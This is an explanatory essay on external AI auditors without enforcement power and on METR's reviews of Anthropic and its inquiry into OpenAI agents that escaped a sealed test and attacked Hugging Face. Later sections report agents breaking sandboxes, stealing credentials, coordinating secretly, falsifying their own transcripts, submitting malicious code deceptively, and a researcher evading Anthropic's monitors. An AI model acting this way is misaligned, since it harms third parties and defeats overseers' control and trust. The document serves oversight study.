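# External auditors of AI developers without enforcement power: independence and legitimacy

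## What an auditor without enforcement power depends on

External auditors of AI developers are outside bodies that test AI models or examine how developers handle risk, and report their findings. They mainly audit frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most of these auditors lack enforcement power, meaning the legal or contractual ability to compel access, order a change, impose a penalty or stop a release. They depend on the developer to grant access, and a developer that has granted it once can refuse it the next time.

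In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an evaluator has two weeks with an unreleased model. On the ninth day, its staff find that a persistent user can get the model to give working help with an attack on hospital software. They tell the developer, which disagrees about how serious the problem is, adds a filter and keeps the launch date. The evaluator's staff think the filter is too weak, but they cannot delay the release because no law or contract gives them a say in it. They also cannot freely publish their findings. Their access agreement lets the developer review the report first and remove confidential material, which makes up almost all of their explanation of why the filter fails.

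HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consulting company ORCAA to audit its product. In *Outsider Oversight*, a comparison of audit systems across industries, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite the conflicting accounts of that audit as a warning that a company can distort even a hired expert's work when the company manages publication. ORCAA may well have done a careful job, but the public had little way to tell.

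### Insiders, consultants and regulators

An audit usually compares how something behaves with a standard for how it should behave. Frontier AI often has no such standard, for example for how much help a model may give with a cyberattack. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a study of auditing in nine high-risk industries, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues also count exploratory evaluation and monitoring as auditing. In this broad sense, an external auditor is any outside body that checks a developer's models, practices or safety claims and reports on them. In AI, such a body is usually called an "evaluator".

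A developer's own safety team does much of the same testing, usually with better access. But its members are employees, and the developer decides what happens to their work. Raji and colleagues point to Google, which dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and to reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) mention in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders also give internal audits little credit because companies rarely share the results with them.

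Like an external auditor, a regulator is outside the company, but it has the legal power to demand documents and punish the company for refusing.

A consultant paid by the company it audits is hard to classify. By convention, a company's audit of its own product is a first-party audit; an audit by its contractual counterparty (such as a customer or someone the customer hires) is a second-party audit; and an audit by an ostensibly independent body is a third-party audit. Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar, and that counts as a third-party audit. But Raji and colleagues also describe a stricter test, under which oversight is external only if the overseer has no direct employment or contractual tie to the company. Business for Social Responsibility would fail this test, as would almost any evaluator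 that has worked on an unreleased AI model, because the developer will want a signed contract before handing the model over. A test that nearly every auditor fails can't separate good arrangements from bad ones, and Raji and colleagues sensibly conclude that one has to look at the terms of each arrangement instead of its label.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent in fact when the party it examines does not influence its judgement. It is independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect such influence. An auditor can have either kind of independence without the other. An evaluator whose director used to work at the developer may judge the developer's model honestly, but outsiders will still wonder whether it did. Another evaluator may have no conflicts of interest on paper, while its staff all hope the developer will hire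 them.

Independence rules can only cover what someone can check. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, an auditor's independence depends partly on what services it sold the platform in the preceding twelve months. When NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, gathered comments on AI accountability, some respondents wanted to borrow the definition of independence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on company accounts. Others advised the agency not to rely heavily on any formal test, because those who pay for an auditor's services can capture the auditor even if it meets every formal requirement.

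The sceptics have a point, but it is less damaging than it seems. Readers of a report cannot observe the auditor's judgement directly, so they have to go by how its contracts, money and past conduct appear, and an auditor with no other source of power needs those readers. For the same reason, Verma and colleagues are too quick to write that external audits result in objective assessments. Being outside the company removes one source of influence, but the auditor can still be influenced by the fee, the invitation and the hope of being invited again.

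### DeAngelo's two probabilities

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave the standard account of how this influence works in 1981. She defined audit quality, in words that Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote, as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Written as a product:

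audit quality = P(discovers the breach) × P(reports the breach, given that it has discovered it)

Because the two probabilities are multiplied, an auditor that is good at finding breaches still has low quality if it rarely reports them. An auditor that finds nine breaches in ten and reports three in ten of those it finds has a quality of 0.27, while a less skilled one that finds half and reports six in ten of those scores 0.30. "Market assessed" means that the probabilities are the ones outsiders assign, so an honest auditor whom nobody trusts also has low quality on this definition.

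DeAngelo's argument about fees concerns the second probability and rests on repeat business. Suppose, for illustration, that the first audit of a company costs the auditor 100, because its staff must learn how the company works, and that each later audit costs 60. Several firms bid for the client, and the winner charges 70 for the first year, a loss of 30. This practice is called low-balling. In later years the auditor charges 75, which the client accepts because changing auditors is a nuisance. The auditor then earns 15 a year above its costs, so it recovers its loss after two such years and profits from then on. Economists call this yearly surplus a quasi-rent. The auditor collects it only while the client stays, and the client knows that. If a manager hints that a critical report would end the relationship, the auditor stands to lose this surplus by reporting.

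DeAngelo's answer to the problem was that an auditor has other clients, who may leave if it is caught hiding a breach for one of them. Their future fees therefore act as a "collateral bond" against cheating. Suppose each client is worth 30 in future surplus and the chance of exposure is one in twenty. A firm with 200 clients that hides a breach puts about 300 at risk, in expectation, to save 30, so it would do better to report the breach. A firm with three clients puts only 3 at risk to save the same 30. She inferred that large audit firms will on the whole be more independent than small ones.

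If that is right, AI evaluation has a problem, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Even an evaluator with a large staff is in the position of the firm with three clients, and its incentive to please a developer is stronger still when a clean report is worth a great deal to that developer. Refusing fees helps but doesn't remove the problem. An evaluator that takes no money from the developer still spends months learning its systems and getting to know its people, and it loses the benefit of that work if the developer doesn't invite it back. The prospect of future access can therefore weaken its independence, as future fees do in DeAngelo's model.

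Simunic and Stein objected that the model depends on auditing having a significant learning curve, which nobody had shown empirically, and that the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a breach was very vague. Some later evidence goes against the simple worry that auditors are easier on big clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report, which is a public warning that the company may not survive. The paper's explanation is that auditors were protecting their reputations.

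An experiment with 73 audit partners from four of the five largest accounting firms provides contrary evidence. *Contingent economic rents* varied whether the audit had been low-balled and whether the client also bought other services. The prospect of future income strengthened the partners' initial wish to keep the client, and that wish biased how they processed information before they reached a decision. This bias is worrying because DeAngelo's auditor sees the breach clearly and decides whether to report it, whereas these partners risked not fully seeing it. Money could then lower the probability of detecting a breach as well as the probability of reporting it, without anyone feeling dishonest. The experiment tested judgement and can't show how often this happens in practice. The most direct evidence on the effect of who pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

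### Three kinds of legitimacy

An auditor also needs legitimacy, because even an independent one may be ignored. Legitimacy is the belief, among those whose reliance matters, that the auditor is entitled to judge and that its judgements deserve weight. In the most widely used general definition, from the sociologist Mark Suchman, an organisation is legitimate roughly when people perceive or assume its conduct to be desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms of the society around it. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review of the research since then, drops the word "desirable", which invites confusion with reputation and status. The change is useful here because people can admire an evaluator's technical work and still question its right to judge a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

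Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, divided legitimacy into pragmatic, moral and cognitive kinds, according to what it rests on.

Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the self-interest of the audience. Companies that are happy with a local accountant often change to a well-known national firm when they first sell shares to the public. Simunic and Stein report the usual allegation that the banks underwriting the sale press companies to switch, but suggest that the change may be rational, because the company benefits when a name that investors recognise makes its accounts more credible.

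An auditor has moral legitimacy when people approve of it as right and proper by some norm. The four largest accounting firms were short of this legitimacy after the 2008 financial crisis. Whittle, Carter and Mueller studied how the firms defended themselves, particularly in a parliamentary inquiry into the concentration of the British audit market. Much of the dispute was over who stood "above the fray" and who had an interest to protect, and even an entirely competent auditor can lose that kind of argument.

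An institution has cognitive legitimacy when people understand it so readily that they don't think to question it. Financial audits long had it. Simunic and Stein describe the traditional view that it made no difference which firm carried out an audit, since all firms worked to the same standards with qualified staff, so readers of accounts had no reason to ask. No AI evaluation is close to having it, and readers have to ask who did the evaluation, what access they had, and what the test measured.

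The kinds of legitimacy also depend on one another. *Seeking legitimacy for new assurance forms* (2011) is a study of a large professional services firm that sold assurance on companies' sustainability reports when this was a new product. The firm's practitioners had to satisfy the clients who paid, the outside readers of the assurance statements, and their own firm's Risk Department, which approved the wording. Clients gain nothing from an assurance that no reader respects, so the practitioners could not become useful to clients until outside readers thought the statements proper. To win over those readers, they first had to persuade the Risk Department to let them write something worth reading. An AI evaluator is in a rather similar position, with the awkward difference that the developer may be the one approving the wording.

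Moral and pragmatic legitimacy must be maintained. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish organisations that people accept without question from those that somebody has recently examined and found proper, and argue that the first group is more secure. Below both are organisations whose legitimacy is disputed, and then those that people regard as illegitimate. Even a leading auditor can lose its standing. Arthur Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world and audited the energy company Enron; Deephouse and colleagues list both among the organisations that scandal destroyed.

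### Command and belief

A company obeys a regulator or a court, whatever it thinks of the reasoning, because it would lose money or its licence if it refused. People act on the findings of an auditor without enforcement power only because they think the findings are probably right, so the auditor loses its authority if they stop thinking so.

Enforcement power does not always make an auditor more effective. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep a medical device off the market, but it has had difficulty assessing devices that use AI. According to Raji and colleagues, it has largely deferred to the companies' own benchmarks, run on limited and retrospective data, which leaves it with little independent knowledge of the devices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested vendors' facial recognition systems for years without measuring whether error rates differed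 between demographic groups. It began measuring this in 2019, after Gender Shades, an audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, an outside group with no enforcement power. It then found that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

Gender Shades is a single success, so it supports only limited conclusions. It worked because a capable public institute took up the matter.

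### Five dependencies

What an auditor without enforcement power can achieve depends on other people's decisions about five things: its selection, its funding, its access, the publication of its findings, and whether anyone is able to act on them. Raji and colleagues use a similar scheme to compare audit systems, but they group selection and pay under independence. For auditors without enforcement power, it is better to separate the two because different parties may control them. For example, a developer can choose the evaluator while a charitable foundation pays its staff.

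An auditor without enforcement power depends on whoever selects it and can replace it next time. In Stein and colleagues' idealised account, an auditor that the audited company selects has a reason to be lenient so that the company selects it again, while one that a public body appoints can earn reappointment through good work. They concede that in practice many publicly appointed auditors also have conflicts of interest, for instance from consulting for the same industry. Whoever selects the auditor often also decides what the audit examines. Critics have faulted Twitter, Facebook and HireVue for audits that focused on fairness, which is comparatively easy to measure, and drew attention away from privacy, misinformation or whether the product worked.

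An auditor's financial independence depends on who pays it and what happens to its income after an unwelcome report. Foundations and governments, like developers, can have views about which findings are helpful and can decline to renew their funding.

Access limits DeAngelo's first probability, the chance that an auditor discovers a problem. The audited company holds the information that the auditor needs, and the framework of Stein and colleagues includes access to its data, technology, offices and staff. An evaluator that can only prompt a finished model will find what a patient customer might find, but it won't learn the results of the developer's own tests or what employees said to one another about them.

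Even when an auditor has done everything right, its findings may not reach the public. NTIA warned that nondisclosure agreements may limit what red-teamers (outsiders who attack a system to expose its weaknesses) can share publicly. A developer may have a contractual right to redact the report before publication. Developers can also use audit results selectively. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised itself as completely accurate across demographic groups according to a method of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation. The claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces.

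Last, someone has to be able to act on the auditor's findings. This may be a regulator, a court, a board of directors, a large customer, or the developer itself if enough of its managers want to listen. Without such a party, the developer can read a sound, fully published report and carry on as before.

### Force without power

The evaluator in the invented case still has some moves left, and none of them requires a legal power over the developer.

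- It can seek publicity, as far as its contract allows. Raji and colleagues credit outside scrutiny of algorithms with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, and the recall or redesign of systems already in use.
- It can resign. An auditor that withdraws from an engagement lets outsiders know that something is wrong, even if confidentiality stops it from explaining what. The threat is probably worth more than the act, since an evaluator that has walked out has also given up its access.
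- It can inform the developer's board, or a regulator, if the contract leaves those channels open. Directors may have heard only the management's version, and a regulator may have the powers that the evaluator lacks.
- It can count on the reliance of others: customers who will not buy without a satisfactory report, insurers who will not cover the product, investors who will not put in money. The Canadian province of British Columbia did something of this sort in forestry, where, as Deephouse and colleagues recount, it decided to grant access to timber only to contractors who could demonstrate acceptable safety standards, in their own operations and in those of their subcontractors. A contractor remained free to ignore the standards, and would then have no trees to cut.

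## METR's reviews of AI developers, 2023 to 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much AI models can do without human help and reviews developers' claims about the risks of their own models. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the group in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, and was called ARC Evals until December 2023. METR has no enforcement power, so its reviews depend on the access developers agree to give it.

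### Early tests and a disclaimer

ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and it did similar work on Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI supplied several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could handle longer texts and had other improvements that mattered for the tests. ARC Evals also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). A model may fail a test only because nobody has trained it for that kind of task, so a failure without fine-tuning is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI conceded in its documentation that a reliable judgement would require both the final model and fine-tuning.

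Confidentiality agreements covered all of this work. ARC Evals had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and no one formally expected the results to affect a decision about release.

Some people took METR for an auditor, but in 2024 it said publicly that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described its tests of those models as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. Its main aim was to develop the science of evaluation for governments, companies or other outsiders to use.

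METR disclaimed this authority partly because it feared "safety-washing", or making a company look safer than anyone has shown it to be. It particularly wanted to dispel the belief that it had an official oversight role at all the labs and would speak up if it saw something alarming. People who believed this would take METR's silence as good news, when its confidentiality agreements would have kept it silent whatever it found. It also worried about discouraging others from founding evaluation organisations. It admitted that it lacked the staff to test every major model at short notice, but thought the developers' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

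The disclaimer was convenient for METR because it gave the organisation a reason not to be judged as an auditor. But METR also said that proper third-party evaluation would need formal arrangements and commitments on access.

### The review of Anthropic's sabotage report

OpenAI moved partway towards this in the summer of 2025. While testing GPT-5, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of facts about the model that had to be true for the test results to mean anything. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

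Anthropic then asked for comments on a risk report of its own. The report covered sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes by itself, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, but not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which it had already released.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in detail. On 20 August Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of the risk report, with the planned redactions marked, and let the team question staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also shared an unredacted critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence behind its conclusion that Opus 4 remained below one of its thresholds for dangerous autonomy. METR got permission to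 talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had tested an early version of the model.

Anthropic also completed the assurance checklist, though METR could not publish the answers. The checklist asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had managed to interview only one person, which is a weak check on a company of Anthropic's size. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistency with the company's.

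METR achieved more with its follow-up questions. Developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, for signs of bad intent. This monitoring is less reliable if training has put pressure on the text itself, because the model may then produce innocent-looking text whatever it goes on to do. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR later said that its questions had helped Anthropic notice miscommunications among its own staff.

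METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion and with its assessment of each of the nine ways it thought sabotage might happen, but disagreed with some of the reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so any bad motives would have shown in what it wrote. METR replied that concealment might not be a complex task. If training had made concealment a habit, the model would not need to plan it in writing, and both the monitors and the alignment tests could miss it. METR still thought this unlikely to produce serious sabotage, mostly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, a reason that will weaken as models improve.

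METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on evidence the public could not see. For instance, it wrote that it accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.1 on the basis of redacted information. Anthropic had also asked METR to judge the redactions in public, and METR found them small and on balance justified. It said only one group of redactions mattered to its assessment: estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers could therefore tell which parts they had to take on trust. METR also had to take the estimates on trust because it could not directly verify them.

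A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. METR's informal understanding was that Anthropic would look for leaked secrets and would not vet the conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. METR acknowledged that it had assumed Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it thought its methods would fail if a developer set out to game the review.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its evidence

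METR continued to review Anthropic's reports in 2026. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that this model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

In its May review, METR criticized Anthropic for relying partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing was doubtful. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More seriously, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

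METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion despite the faults it found, because newer evidence supported the conclusion. METR's own tests had shown the model's limits, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR did well here by DeAngelo's measure, since it both found the faults and reported them. But someone who reads only the verdict will learn that an outside evaluator agreed with Anthropic and will miss the faults.

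### The Frontier Risk Report

In these reviews, METR criticised an argument that Anthropic had made. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which agreed to take part. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), says it structured the pilot and negotiated the agreements.

The developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the chain of thought, and to non-public information about how they used AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence would appear, according to METR posts reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

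METR's main question was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

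METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

METR considered only agents that intentionally cause harm inside an AI company, not, for example, criminals who use a model as a tool. The evidence came from February and March 2026, and METR forecast that the reassuring half of its conclusion would not hold for long. METR relied on the companies for part of its evidence, such as their statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible.

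METR was able to test one safeguard, Anthropic's monitors, for itself. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat, because these models have to reason in writing on hard tasks.

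In the progress report for its donors, METR described its own work here as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. One clear advantage of the format is that a developer declining to join the next round will be conspicuous if the other three take part.

### Two inquiries in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 METR and Anthropic agreed on an inquiry into incidents involving Claude agents. In July METR had already set out which questions an outside investigation of such incidents should answer, what access it might require and how investigators should share the results. It had also investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Updates* lists no findings on the Claude incidents up to 5 November, but it also omits the Frontier Risk Report, so METR may have published findings without listing them there. The Indian Express'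 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* distinguishes METR's investigation of hacking incidents by AI agents from its 5 November study of Anthropic's research.

In this study, METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI development. If each model helps to build the next one faster, capabilities may advance faster than safeguards. METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

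METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR estimated that this index was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

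The result varies considerably with the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other analysis methods gave multiples between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain this gap, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that employees had answered with little effort, and that one person's gain does not produce an equal gain for the company. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next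 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work.

METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier in the documentation of its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae attributes the higher estimate to METR's inside access to data on unreleased models.

The publication terms were stricter than those of 2025. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR submitted about 100 pages. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic then removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could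 not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

Readers know from the disclosure that some evidence is missing, but not in which direction it would change their views. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

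On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers what Anthropic had told the public in August about the same subject. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also said that the public report understated the acceleration.

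The public version of Anthropic's report said that AI was not yet speeding up research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out.

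### What the reviews changed

METR's reviews led to several recorded changes at Anthropic, nearly all of them edits to documents. In 2025 Anthropic corrected its account of the training pressure on the chain of thought. On METR's recommendation, it also told readers that it had shared the redacted estimates of computation with METR. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. These counts are only a rough measure of how many issues Anthropic addressed, because some in the final version were new and Anthropic had also addressed others that METR raised in conversation.

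Most of this comes from METR, which has an interest in showing that its work matters. One item is easier to check because Anthropic later described, in the published documentation for Haiku 4.5, how it had dealt with the training pressure on several models. This confirms that Anthropic made the disclosure, but not that METR caused it.

Other changes were still only promised or expected when METR and Anthropic described them. METR expected Anthropic to amend both of the reports METR reviewed in early 2026, and had already reviewed the intended changes. After the November assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of the company's progress, along with new safety measures. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he did not say that METR's findings had prompted the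 measures.

None of these changes involved delaying a release or withdrawing a model. The 2025 review was unlikely to lead to either, because it covered models that customers were already using. Its best result was probably the discovery about training, because Anthropic learned that it had been wrong about its own model.

### Unearned credibility

Critics can say that such reviews give developers credibility they have not earned. Anthropic invites METR, decides what it sees and can cut what it writes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. In October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed that the risk was low, and a developer can quote that agreement and leave out the criticism. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator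 METR employee-level access to its models*, which reports a later arrangement for embedded evaluators, mentions a wider concern among researchers that the leading labs have too much influence over independent reviews.

McCandlish's response shows how a developer can benefit even from an uncomfortable report. He said METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his own. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A finding that its models are improving twice as fast is a warning about safety, but some investors will have read it as good news.

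METR has a reasonable answer to part of this. It said in 2024 that it was not providing oversight, and it publishes its disagreements and the terms of its access. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. In November it told readers that they had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. It also argues that an outsider who has seen the private evidence provides some accountability for claims that nobody else outside the company can check.

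This answers the charge that METR misleads people, but it doesn't address the problem that developers choose whether to be reviewed. A developer that expects a damning review can decline to ask for one, and the public will probably never hear of it. The November assessment is the best evidence that METR is not simply friendly. It criticised Anthropic's public statements at an awkward time, and thezvi says METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up. But METR has not yet told Anthropic that one of its models poses a high risk of catastrophe, so nobody knows how either side would behave if it did.

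Business Standard quotes METR's president, Chris Painter, as telling an interviewer that the organisation is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". The public has no way to hold METR to this and cannot read the full November report. thezvi, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the report.

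## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI

METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly dealt with harm that AI models might do. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI asked METR to help explain how the agents had behaved.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. For the test, it turned off some of its usual safeguards and ran the models as agents in environments it had tried to seal off from the internet. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had taken login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

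Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July.

### The terms of the invitation

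On 28 July METR publicly called for structured investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log them systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. A day later METR had an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) announced it in an update to its first account of the attack and named Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, as METR's partner.

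Three people carried out the inquiry: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood employee on contract to METR. As in its other risk assessments, METR took no fee but accepted free use of the developer's models, in this case worth about $400,000. The team therefore depended on OpenAI for both its main research tool and its evidence. METR is funded by donations, and on 14 August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents.

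METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, and METR concluded that it had. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

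The agreement let the investigators examine the agents closely, but it excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. It also excluded three subjects that METR had wanted such inquiries to cover: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

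### Three visits

The team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first.

On that visit, the team began with about 80 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in. The team asked for more transcripts and received about 200. Late on the last day, it also got the full message board that the agents had improvised to communicate. In its first draft, METR told OpenAI that it could not draw confident conclusions.

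METR then asked for a much broader set of records, but offered to continue without them if it could describe the gap in its report. OpenAI accepted because gathering everything would have taken much longer. On the second visit, the team measured the gap by drawing 100 messages at random from the board. It found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them, and found only three of those agents. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

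OpenAI invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time OpenAI had selected them with a simple search, similar to one METR had proposed. METR calculated that it now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The extra records changed the findings. The team did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had ended the inquiry after the first visit, METR could have written an honest report that missed this. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the inquiry twice, but it was not required to. An investigator with a legal right to the records could have demanded them at the start.

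The team also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself or question the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to that model, even for its own researchers. The team relied on OpenAI's attestation that nobody had redacted any of the transcripts, and it noticed no sign of redaction.

### AI agents read the evidence

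Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). This was too much for them to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model was one of the two in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents.

METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but wrote that it could not rule this out. It did catch ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were summarising. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. A second analysis agent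 checked the summary for the team and suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem.

The team checked what it could by hand, but the analysis agents had produced well over a thousand pages. METR thought human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. This weakness affects the findings about the agents' motives, which depend a good deal on a model's judgement, more than it affects the count of messages on the board.

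### The findings and the editing

METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined quickly. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few avoided particular steps for ethical reasons. In its search, METR found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

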